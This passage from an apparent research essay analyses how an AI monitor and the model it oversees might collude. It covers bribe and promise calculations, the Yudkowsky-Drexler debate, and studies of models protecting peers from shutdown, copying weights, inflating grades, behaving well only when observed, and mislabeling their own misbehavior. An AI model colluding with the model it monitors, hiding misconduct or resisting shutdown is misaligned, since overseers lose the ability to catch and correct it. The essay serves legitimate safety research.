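In AI monitoring, the humans are the principal, the monitor is the supervisor and the overseen model is the agent. The terms s and k correspond to the 40% loss, because a promise that may fail is worth less than cash. The assumption about proof also fits well when the chain of thought is plain, because the monitor can quote the passage about the outside server and the engineer can look it up. If seeing the danger requires following twenty pages of database theory, the engineer has to trust the monitor. Economists who extended the model to such unverifiable reports found that a supervisor is still useful only under stricter conditions, one of which is that bribes must lose some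 of their value when they are transferred.

An agent can also pay a supervisor in advance to stop looking, rather than paying for a false report afterward. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this case. A monitor could do the equivalent by skimming the transcript, so that it never finds anything to hide. According to the paper, the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. That is mildly reassuring for chains of thought with openly stated plans, but less so for those that take real effort to understand.

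In a company, the principal can afford to follow Tirole's rule because the agent's gain comes from the principal's own money, so the principal never has to pay the supervisor more than the pretense would have cost. An AI that escaped human control might gain far more than its developer owns. Suppose B in the first case is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the plan has a 10% chance of success, the overseen model would keep its promise one time in five, and people catch half of all silences. Silence would still be worth almost 10,000 to the monitor. At those odds, people would have to offer the monitor about a hundredth of whatever the overseen model could promise, in return for reporting.

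*a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips. Its owners offer it two more paperclips for good work. It would like them, but it is also discussing with other AIs how to divide the galaxy, and could get an extra star system for covering for one of them today.

The comparison assumes that the AI wants as much as possible of something. A monitor that cared only about its developer keeping a copy of it in storage would value a galaxy no more than a hard drive, and the developer could provide the hard drive much more reliably. Whether to reward monitors for reporting is a design question that the size of the stake doesn't settle in advance. A developer can also reduce the stake by limiting what the overseen model can access. A model that can reach only one billing database has much less to offer the monitor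 than one that runs the company's data centers, though it is also less useful.

### A city of sociopaths

Yudkowsky and Soares think that once AIs become capable enough, no reward will keep them informing on one another. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a city of sociopaths that a few children nominally govern. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure to reward any who inform on the others. This works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

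Yudkowsky and Soares think the pressure to collude would be greatest if people used AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values. If the project succeeded, any AI with different aims would lose its last chance to pursue them on a large scale. They compare this to asking the sociopaths to finish a ritual that makes the children rulers forever and leaves the sociopaths a pittance. In the formula, this lowers R, possibly below zero, because each honest report brings the project closer to success. A monitor could then prefer silence even if the overseen model offered it little in return.

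AIs whose aims differ from ours will probably have different aims from one another too, but they might still cooperate, so playing them off against each other could fail. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2022. An AI that secretly wants staples designs a new technology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the design contains code, which the checker can read but the humans can't, for a new superintelligence that would divide everything between the two AIs.

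The *common sense argument* doesn't rely on such exotic agreements. Powerful parties that hated each other have often cooperated to exploit a weaker one, as rival colonial powers did in the same territory. The essay attributes this to how often they talk. A local tribe might make one of the powers a sensible offer, but the two powers meet much more often with each other than with the tribe, and each meeting is another chance to improve on the tribe's offer. A monitor also has much more contact with the overseen model than with the engineer, since it reads several hundred pages from the model each night and writes the engineer three lines. But an ordinary monitor can't bargain with the model as the colonial powers could with each other, because it can only read what the model writes.

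### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler has argued for years that people can avoid collusion by arranging AI systems so that conspiring is a losing strategy, even for very capable and entirely selfish systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

Drexler first questions whether a capable system needs plans of its own. A company can have some models propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out small pieces of the work or check budgets and legal compliance, while people make the choices. None of these models needs to remember past work or have goals for the future. This is in effect an argument for keeping B at zero. But Drexler also wants the arrangement to still work if some of the models turn out to have aims, and he lists six conditions that affect how hard it is for them to collude.

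| Condition | What makes collusion harder | One monitor reading one overseen model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Many | Two |
| Effect of a single defector | Ruins the scheme | A report from the monitor ruins it, but there is no other monitor to report |
| Similarity | Different histories and opposed aims | Often the same developer and similar training |
| Communication | Few, narrow channels | The monitor reads everything, but can't normally answer |
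| Repetition | One-off decisions that others can't observe | The monitor can start afresh with each transcript |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little | The monitor needs a good deal of context to judge the work |

According to Drexler's essay, the conditions that would disrupt collusion are often good engineering practice anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will consult several different models, add critics, and give each only the information its task requires.

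The formula shows why using more monitors should help. Suppose that twenty monitors read each transcript in the second case, and the overseen model has to divide its promised 100 among them. Each monitor then expects a benefit of 5, and the value of silence drops from 26.5 to 0.85, below the value of reporting, which is 1. Another monitor might also report. If each of ten monitors independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten do is only 35%, which gives a monitor that can calculate this another reason to report first.

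Both calculations depend on the monitors being different. Ten copies of one model, given the same transcript, will mostly reach the same verdict, so the chance that all of them stay silent is still about 90%. Drexler accepts that, for some purposes, several copies have to count as a single source. The first calculation also assumes the overseen model must divide the benefit. If every monitor wants human oversight to end, one successful escape might satisfy all twenty.

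Larger groups can be more dangerous when a plot needs a minimum number of members and can survive a few refusals. Dictators purge their inner circles partly because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. One reader raised this danger as an objection, but it applies less to monitors, since a single report with a quotation in it can be enough to expose the plan.

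Yudkowsky replied that it takes some hubris to expect twenty entities much smarter than people not to cooperate with one another if they can all do better by doing so. He did not offer a proof, and conceded that some sets of AIs wouldn't collude, particularly relatively weak ones. But he doubted that such weak systems could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weak systems could work on defenses, and that people shouldn't dismiss a promising approach without something close to a theorem. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't would not refute him.

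The two are partly talking about different systems. Yudkowsky's concession covers AIs that are too weak to coordinate well, which may include most of the monitors in use today. A developer who wants to keep the same design as its models improve can take little comfort from the concession, because nobody knows at what point it stops applying.

In his essay, Christiano questions whether the incentives matter so much. Developers can use training to select a monitor that finds convincing objections to another model's work, so they don't have to persuade it to be honest. For Yudkowsky's argument to succeed, he says, both AIs must want to cooperate and this selection must fail to produce useful checks. His point is a good one wherever people can verify the objections. In the billing job, a developer can plant a thousand rigged tests and keep the version of the monitor that reports the most. But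 selection works only on the cases that people stage, and Christiano's own remark about training applies here too. A monitor that hoped to keep its influence would report all thousand and wait for an offer that was both real and large.

### Only two players

A commenter who found Drexler convincing later added the qualification that making collusion very unlikely takes careful design and a large group of systems. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky about unrestricted games between two players, such as a debate between two AIs, and expected the chance of collusion in them to approach certainty as the players became superintelligent.

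The simplest form of chain-of-thought monitoring, with one monitor and one overseen model, is a poor design by the standards of Drexler's list. No third party can offer a better deal or expose them, the whole benefit of silence goes to one recipient, and the overseen model can identify which model must stay silent. Both models also probably came from the same research program.

The monitor can't bargain freely with the model it oversees. Unlike debaters, who see and answer each other's arguments, it can't ask what share it would get for staying silent or demand a better one. A developer can also erase the monitor's memory after each transcript, so that the two models never build up a history of favors. The monitor can still signal indirectly. If it passes a plan and the action goes ahead, the overseen model learns something about what the monitor will tolerate, and after many such actions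 it might learn a lot.

Limiting what the monitor knows is harder. A monitor has little reason to take an offer seriously if it doesn't know that it is reading the work of a more capable model, or that this model could leave the company's network. But the monitors in the cybersecurity exercises made mistakes partly because they misunderstood the setting. A company that withholds context to prevent collusion may therefore catch less of the ordinary misbehavior, which is far more common.

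### What an AI's promise is worth

In the billing job, the monitor has to keep its side of the bargain first, by staying silent until the overseen model has escaped. After that, the overseen model no longer needs the monitor's silence. The monitor can't enforce the bargain by threatening to tell the engineer, because the engineer can no longer undo the escape and might well delete the monitor.

Current models don't reliably keep their word either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine leading models into six classic games from economics. In one game, diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive dish that the others help pay for. A model was told that it had publicly promised to order the cheap dish and what the others had promised, and then it chose in private. Across all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of the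 scenarios. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

The researchers assigned those promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a commitment it didn't choose. In their companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models made their own announcements over ten rounds. The share of promises broken varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the least hardworking member limits what the whole group earns, but broke 61.9% of its promises in one where somebody has to volunteer to pay a cost. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its promises, depending on the game. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds.

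The games are played for points, with nobody's freedom at stake, so they give only a rough idea of k. Broken promises also weren't always selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama models repeatedly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheaper one, which left everybody better off. If the overseen model kept its promises at the 43.4% rate implied by the first study, silence would be worth −0.3 to the monitor in the first case of the decision model and about 19 in the second. Unreliable promises therefore protect people by making silence unattractive when the plan is poor and the checking is good, but the monitor could still gain a lot from a rather untrustworthy partner if the plan is likely to work and few people are checking.

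Some promises fail because the agent's deployment gives it no means of keeping them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make such promises, for instance when they have no memory between sessions. The billing agent's session ends in the morning, so its offer will be carried out only if it can leave a note for its later copies and they choose to honor it. The monitor may also have been replaced by then, since companies replace their models every few months. A promise about the distant future therefore has value only to a monitor that cares about what happens after its retirement.

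*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, suggests how capable AIs might overcome these problems. They could inspect each other's minds directly, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that represents them both. People couldn't join such agreements because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. A monitor also might not conclude that a model that cheats humans will cheat AIs too, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief.

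Some researchers go further and argue that very capable AIs wouldn't need to exchange offers, because good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions. Each AI could predict what the other would do by working out what it would do itself. In the *common sense argument*, the AIs are like two suspects who know each other so well that they give the same false alibi without rehearsing it, while a third suspect, who knows neither of them, gives a different one. The essay treats this argument as plausible but doesn't rely on it.

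Christiano doubts that AIs reading each other's code will matter much for early cooperation between them. He expects the systems to be too messy, so an AI that wants to understand another will have to study its behavior with much the same tools that people use. This seems right for the neural networks of 2026, whose developers can barely interpret them. It also suggests a limit on k. If people can't tell whether the overseen model is sincere, a monitor with the same tools can't be very sure either. Another commenter argued that most of the proposed ways for AIs to establish trust in each other would also help people oversee them. For example, if two AIs can arrange a plot by email, an overseer can pose as one of them. The exception is a method that only a very capable AI could use, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a method to appear.

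Chain-of-thought monitoring complicates this, because the monitor can read the reasoning of the model making the offer. In *When Agents Lie*, each model first wrote a private plan, then made its announcement, and then acted. In the games where models broke their word most often, they had already planned to do so in more than 90% of cases. A monitor could read such plans, which the other players couldn't see, so it would often know whether the overseen model meant to cheat it. An offer would be more believable than most if the plan behind it showed no such intent. But an overseen model that knew its plan would be read could write a reassuring one, just as it could for a human reader, and Shi and colleagues caution that the written plans may not reflect what the models compute.

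All of this matters only if the monitor needs a promise before it will stay silent. If both models would prefer that their company stopped retraining them, the monitor gains from the other's escape even if the other breaks its promise, so k is effectively 1. Models with similar training are presumably more likely to share such an aim, if they have such aims at all. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to read the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to read that of its successor. A monitor from another developer would probably have less in common with the overseen model, but the company would have to share its best model's reasoning with a competitor's system.

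## How current models treat the models they judge

A monitor that shares an aim with the model it oversees can stay silent without being promised anything. Researchers have looked for one such aim, preventing the shutdown of AI models, by having models grade others whose survival depends on the grade. A lenient grade alone is weak evidence of that aim, because a judge can also be lenient when it is rewarded for accepting the work or when the work is its own.

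### Grading a model that could be shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) sets its tests in a fictional AI company. In the grading task, one model, the critic, scores 20 answers from another model, the peer. A peer that scores below a set threshold goes out of service, and the answers are bad enough that an honest critic has to fail the peer. In another version, the critic reads a year of financial data for the peer and gives it a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines call for a C, which means shutdown.

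The instructions never ask the critic to protect the peer. The critic only learns, usually from a company file or its own stored memory, how well the two have worked together. The researchers varied this history to make the peer cooperative, mixed or uncooperative. They also left out any language stressing the task's importance. This matters because Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to save themselves when prompts lacked such language, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

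All eight models protected the peer model in some way, even when they recognized it as uncooperative, and the effect was stronger for cooperative peers. The eight were Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies.

The most striking rates come from tasks other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server in up to 97%. A monitor that can only read a transcript and return a verdict couldn't do either, so these figures don't estimate how often a monitor would file a false report.

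Some critics inflated failing scores to keep the peer above the threshold. The researchers gave the models a scratch pad and told them that nobody would monitor it. In it, Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer over the threshold. An engineer who saw only the scores might have mistaken the inflation for honest error, so the monitor's chain of thought is worth reading as well as the overseen model's.

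In another version, the critic believed in some trials that people were monitoring it and in others that they were not. Some critics graded accurately only when they thought they were being monitored. A company that audits its monitor openly could therefore overestimate how accurate it is.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task outright, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeals process. A refusal is inconvenient for the company but much less dangerous than a false grade, because the engineer learns that nobody has judged the work. Protecting a peer is common but not universal. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on similar shutdown decisions. Some worked around the decision, some refused on principle, and some complied fully.

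Dawn Song, who led the research by Potter and colleagues, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The models may be playing a role, copying patterns from their training data, or applying their safety training too broadly, so that shutting down a model counts as harming someone. They may also really prefer to keep other models running.

The peer offers the critic nothing, yet this case exposes a gap in the earlier argument that a monitor with nothing to gain would report. That argument relied on reporting being worth something to the monitor, but a critic that regards the peer's shutdown as a harm may prefer not to report even if nobody offers it anything.

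### The same leniency toward a human employee

An independent replication tested five of the eight models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not always its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, while some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points off. The original team had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup and got different results. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure may not describe the current version.

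The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same, including the record of past cooperation. Across the four models tested, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. The critics' own reports confirmed that they had understood which peers were human.

This result makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation. The critics seem reluctant to give anyone a bad mark when it would have severe consequences, as many human managers are. The two rates may still differ, however. If each condition had 50 trials, as in the main replication, a real difference of nearly 20 percentage points could be mistaken for chance in a single comparison.

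If so, it might help not to tell a monitor what will happen to the model it judges. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. Three open models judged the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with or without a sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote them. In one version of the sentence, low scores would lead to retraining, and in another, to permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

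The judges became slightly more lenient. Gupta and colleagues report that "unsafe" verdicts fell by about three percentage points on average, but the effect is less consistent in their detailed results, which average to a drop of about 2.7 points on one set of safety questions and only 0.5 on the other. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred on borderline responses when the judges were told that high scores meant release. The researchers had expected this to make the judges stricter. But leniency in that case also favors the judged model, so the experiment can't distinguish favoritism from a general tendency to be more lenient when the stakes are high.

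One of the judges, a version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning, but a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments found no mention of the consequences. A person reading that reasoning would have found nothing wrong, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's scratch pad revealed its motive. All three judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether more capable judges protect more

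In the replication, which tested five Qwen3.5 models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, larger models mostly protected their peers less, though protection did not fall at every step up in size. If ability made monitors less loyal, protection should have risen with size. The smallest model often did not read its memory, so in those trials it did not know its history with the peer. A one-sentence reminder raised the share of trials in which it read its memory from about 46% to 99%.

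Giving a model more time to reason is another way to make it more capable, but the effect on protectiveness varied by model. In the task where the critic could copy the peer's weights, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective. Kimi K3 showed no consistent pattern.

These results count against the simple claim that more capable monitors are less loyal, but they cover only one family of models and one kind of disloyalty. The decline in disloyalty also has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may have learned more from their safety training, which would be good news. Or they may be better at recognizing a test and behaving well during it, in which case they could be less loyal in real use than these results suggest.

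The results also provide little evidence about temptation, because the peers in these experiments made no offers. The replication gives no reason to think that *b*, the greatest ability at which people can still rely on a monitor, lies within the range of the Qwen models, but *b* might fall within that range if a peer made the monitor a real and valuable offer.

The transcripts of Kimi K2.5 are mildly encouraging. In 99% of the cases where it protected the peer against instructions, its chain of thought acknowledged the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead. But training can change how openly a model does this. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of later training. Its overall rate of misbehavior hardly changed, but copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who measured only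 copying would have thought that training had largely solved the problem.

### Favoring one's own family

Models may also treat some models better than others. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how considerately five models treated other models in seven settings. In one, a model managed a second model that had received hostile comments on its code, and the researchers checked whether the manager comforted it. In another, a model chose whether to give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another model could get some work done.

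Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate toward models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate toward its own. Averaged over all settings, treatment of own-family and other-family models differed by up to 13 percentage points. When the other model was a Claude, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias in 10% of cases and denied it in 3%. In most cases it did not mention the other model's identity.

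Comforting another model is very different from lying for it, and Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between such consideration and collusion in current models. The finding that models show this consideration still matters for companies that use one of their own models to monitor another. These companies could withhold the monitored model's name from the monitor, or use a monitor from another developer.

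Agents have also helped one another outside such tests. According to Cassel and colleagues, the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that agents had joined the attack from "a general inclination to help their peers." Some sacrificed their own task scores to try out techniques for the others. These agents were working on related tasks and none was supposed to be monitoring the rest, so a model explicitly told to report misbehavior might act differently.

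### A reward for accepting

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of models that check each other's work over repeated rounds. In each round, both models examine a Python function for bugs, exchange short messages about what they found, and accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, a model may accept only if it has seen the complete record of the other's checks. That record is at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so a model that follows the rules must reject every time.

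A model earned 10 points for each correct verdict on whether its partner's work was right. The work usually was right, so accepting it usually earned the points. The points came from the experiment, not the partner, and nobody rewarded the models for hiding a mistake.

Many pairs that received a reward soon began accepting each other's work in the same round, while pairs that never received one never did. Cahyono calls this collusion, a term that here covers more than a monitor passing misbehavior it has recognized. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had begun accepting, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both models accepted in the rounds that followed.

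| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the models know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
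| The reward stops and both models lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A judge that was weighing a benefit should have gone back to the rules once it learned that the benefit was gone, but most of these models did not. Even GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% was inconsistent across pairs. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the reward had ended and that it should still follow the protocol, then accepted anyway.

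Replacing one member of the pair gave a similar result. After the reward had stopped, the model that kept its memory still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of the newcomer's work, in the same order as in the table, while the newcomers accepted nothing. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference, which rules out loyalty to a particular partner, at least for that model. It had apparently learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, even from a new partner.

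If the reward continued, the newcomers also learned to accept. Pairs with one experienced GPT-6-Luna accepted each other's work again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both members were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always started accepting within five rounds, whether or not one member was experienced. Acceptance also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different company's model.

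When Cahyono removed the limit on message length, so that the complete records fit, and planted faulty work, the experienced models went back to proper checking and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Before that, they had been waiving a rule that was impossible to satisfy, as people also do, rather than ignoring bad work.

This is therefore weak evidence about bribery but fairly good evidence about habit. A monitor that has learned to approve work without checking it properly may keep doing so after its developer corrects the incentive. The tests also support erasing a monitor's memory after each transcript. Erasing all of it ended the behavior in every case, but erasing only part of it failed in eight of nine combinations of model and memory type. Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun accepting fairly quickly, so the habit may be less persistent in others.

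### Leniency toward one's own actions

Some systems save money by asking a model to check what it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) tested whether this makes the check less reliable. They had ten models rate the same action both in a fresh conversation, where it was presented as material from a user, and in a conversation where it appeared as something the model itself had just written.

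The models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own. In one coding test, a model rating its own work in a fresh conversation distinguished working programs from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When it gave the rating in the same reply as the program, the AUC fell to 0.89. The ratings rose most for broken programs, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction when the code appeared as their own.

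The worst cases involved confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking them as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Increases this large were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its bias. The bias depended more on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models could therefore miss this bias.

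In this case, the model was offered nothing and had nothing to gain. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that the bias has the same cause as deliberate collusion, though the effect on the person reading the report is similar. The bias is also much easier to fix than collusion, because a separate monitor that reads the transcript in a fresh conversation avoids most of it. This is one advantage of using a cheap, weaker monitor instead of asking the overseen model to check itself.

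### Asking models to report themselves

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested an arrangement that relies on the overseen model to call a monitor when it misbehaves. They gave four models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) one tool for sending a report to an AI monitor and another for sending one to a human. The tasks gave the models a chance to misbehave in three ways: following a hint instead of solving a problem, using what looked like a leaked answer, and tailoring advice to a user's age or a similar attribute. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether the model should have reported itself.

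When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring them to use one of the tools raised this to 87%, and linking tool use to their evaluation raised it to 147%, so they filed more reports than there were cases that warranted one. The extra reports were not very informative. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases medium or high in severity, but the models labeled 474 of those low. When Golchin and Wetter write that models never report high-severity misbehavior, they appear to mean that models never label it high-severity.

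Most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter offered them a choice between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, with otherwise identical descriptions. The models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead. The researchers conclude that models choose whichever monitor they think is least strict and make up the reasons they give, such as saving a person's time.

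That conclusion seems too strong. A model trained on human writing would have learned that senior people's time is valuable, and an employee who thought a problem was minor wouldn't take it to the head of the department either. The low reporting rate is also ambiguous, because a model swayed by a hint may have failed to detect its misbehavior rather than hidden it. The mislabeled severity is consistent with both explanations.

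The study is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone. The models may have avoided a bad outcome by keeping quiet, but nobody offered them anything in return, so the study is little evidence of how a separate monitor would respond to a bribe.

### A job offer during an audit

The closest published test of a promised benefit comes from accounting. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models estimate account balances on behalf of a human auditor. In each case, the evidence supported one particular figure. The model then received a message that asked it to reconsider but offered no new evidence. In some trials, the message came from the client's chief financial officer, who mentioned that the client would soon be hiring and that the auditor would have a good chance of getting a job if the audit went well.

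The models almost never gave in to the job hint. They referred the matter to a senior person at the audit firm in 611 of 742 trials with the hint, compared with 40 of 742 when the officer added an irrelevant remark about moving offices. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did so every time. Granite 4.2 30B, a small open model that was the worst at finding the right figure, did so in only 1 of 32 trials. The strongest models were among the most reliable, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 referred the matter less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

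They were less consistent when the hint came from inside the firm. When the auditor's boss mentioned an upcoming promotion round, the three GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72% of trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang points out that the profession's code of ethics deals explicitly with job offers from clients but leaves a boss's hint largely to the auditor's judgment. The models seem reliable where a well-known rule applies, but no comparable rule yet covers offers from one AI to another.

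The experiment has the right structure because the party being examined offers something in return for a better verdict. But the offer comes from a person, and the benefit goes to the auditor. A model with its own aims might not care about a human's career but still care about getting more computing time or avoiding retraining. The hint was also mild, and the models could reject it without losing anything.

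Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the overseen model offers the monitor something that would benefit the monitor. Researchers could run one by giving monitors of different abilities the same records of misbehavior, with and without an offer in the chain of thought, and comparing how often they report each version. Detecting a small effect would take a large sample. For example, distinguishing a recall of 75% from one of 70% takes roughly 1,250 transcripts of each kind if the two sets are independent. The most capable monitors might also recognize the offers as staged and report them for that reason.

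## Chains of monitors of rising ability

A company may have no single monitor that is both capable enough to follow its strongest model's reasoning and dependable enough to trust. It could instead use a chain of monitors, in which people check a modestly capable AI, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the strongest model.

Suppose the overseen model scores 200 on an ability scale and the best monitor that people trust scores 80, a gap of 120 points. Adding two monitors between them, with scores of 120 and 160, reduces each gap to 40 points. In the billing job, the monitor that scores 160 would read the overseen model's notes, the one that scores 120 would read that monitor's notes, and the one that scores 80 would report to the engineer. Developers already build the top link of such a chain when they have a model read its successor's reasoning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6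 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Armstrong's chain

In *Chaining God* (2008), written long before anyone had such models, Stuart Armstrong proposed that a very powerful AI be checked at each step by itself and by a chain of "gradually lesser intelligences" reaching down to people. The AI at the top would work out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people would decide whether those consequences were acceptable. Armstrong thought this suited people, who are hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described the plan as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust."

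Joshua Fox's summary, *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, explains that the lower levels all stay active after approving the next one, so that they can keep checking.

The Alignment Forum wiki entry *AGI Chaining* lists Armstrong's rules. If an AI at any level, or another party, reports that the AI is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and everything restarts from scratch. The same happens if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can prevent it, people can only negotiate. If the chain breaks without anybody noticing, "we're probably doomed."

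Under the restart rule, 41% of sound chains will have to start again if each of five levels has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. Restarts also make unnoticed failures a larger share of accepted chains than of all attempts. Suppose half of all attempts produce a sound chain, 45% produce a bad one that some level reports, and 5% produce a bad one that no level reports. Each reported chain is restarted, so about 9% of the chains that people finally accept are bad, compared with 50% if they accepted every first attempt.

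Armstrong admitted that the method gives up much of what a powerful AI could offer, and thought it unlikely to lead close to the best possible future. The chain would learn only from the values people hold now. Each AI could improve only as far as its creator could still understand it, and supervision at every level would slow development. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *AGI Chaining*, adds that the AI at the top would lose time waiting for consent from the bottom of the chain before it could act. If one live monitor adds 20 minutes to an agent's task, as in the earlier example, four monitors in a row would add 80.

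Some of these drawbacks arise because Armstrong aimed to settle the morals of a godlike AI. A company that wants to know whether a model rigged a test would mainly face delays and the need to hold back any model that its predecessor can't follow.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) make a more basic criticism in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They argue that a chain seems to replace the problem of building one safe AI with the possibly harder problem of building several. People still need a trustworthy AI at the bottom, and creating one isn't necessarily easier than creating a trustworthy superintelligence. In a chain of today's monitors, the bottom level is probably the easiest to vouch for, because a company can use a small, old model that it has tested for years.

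### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a chain would work. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually more capable model that tries to get past it, and they rate both players with Elo scores, which come from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O) / 400))

where O is the overseer's score at this game and M is the other model's. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. An overseer that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

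These scores measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used each model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play properly, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line, then levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

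They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their results roughly followed the predicted shape, with a second plateau once models had found the winning strategy. The lower plateau resembles the threshold view of monitoring and the sloping part resembles the gap view, so one curve can fit both views.

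### Four oversight games

The researchers then tried four games closer to real oversight. The success rates below are their estimates for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with whatever number of steps works best.

| Game | What the overseen side tries to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers, who vote on whom to eliminate | Overseer | 13.5% |
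| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a working program | Overseen side | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

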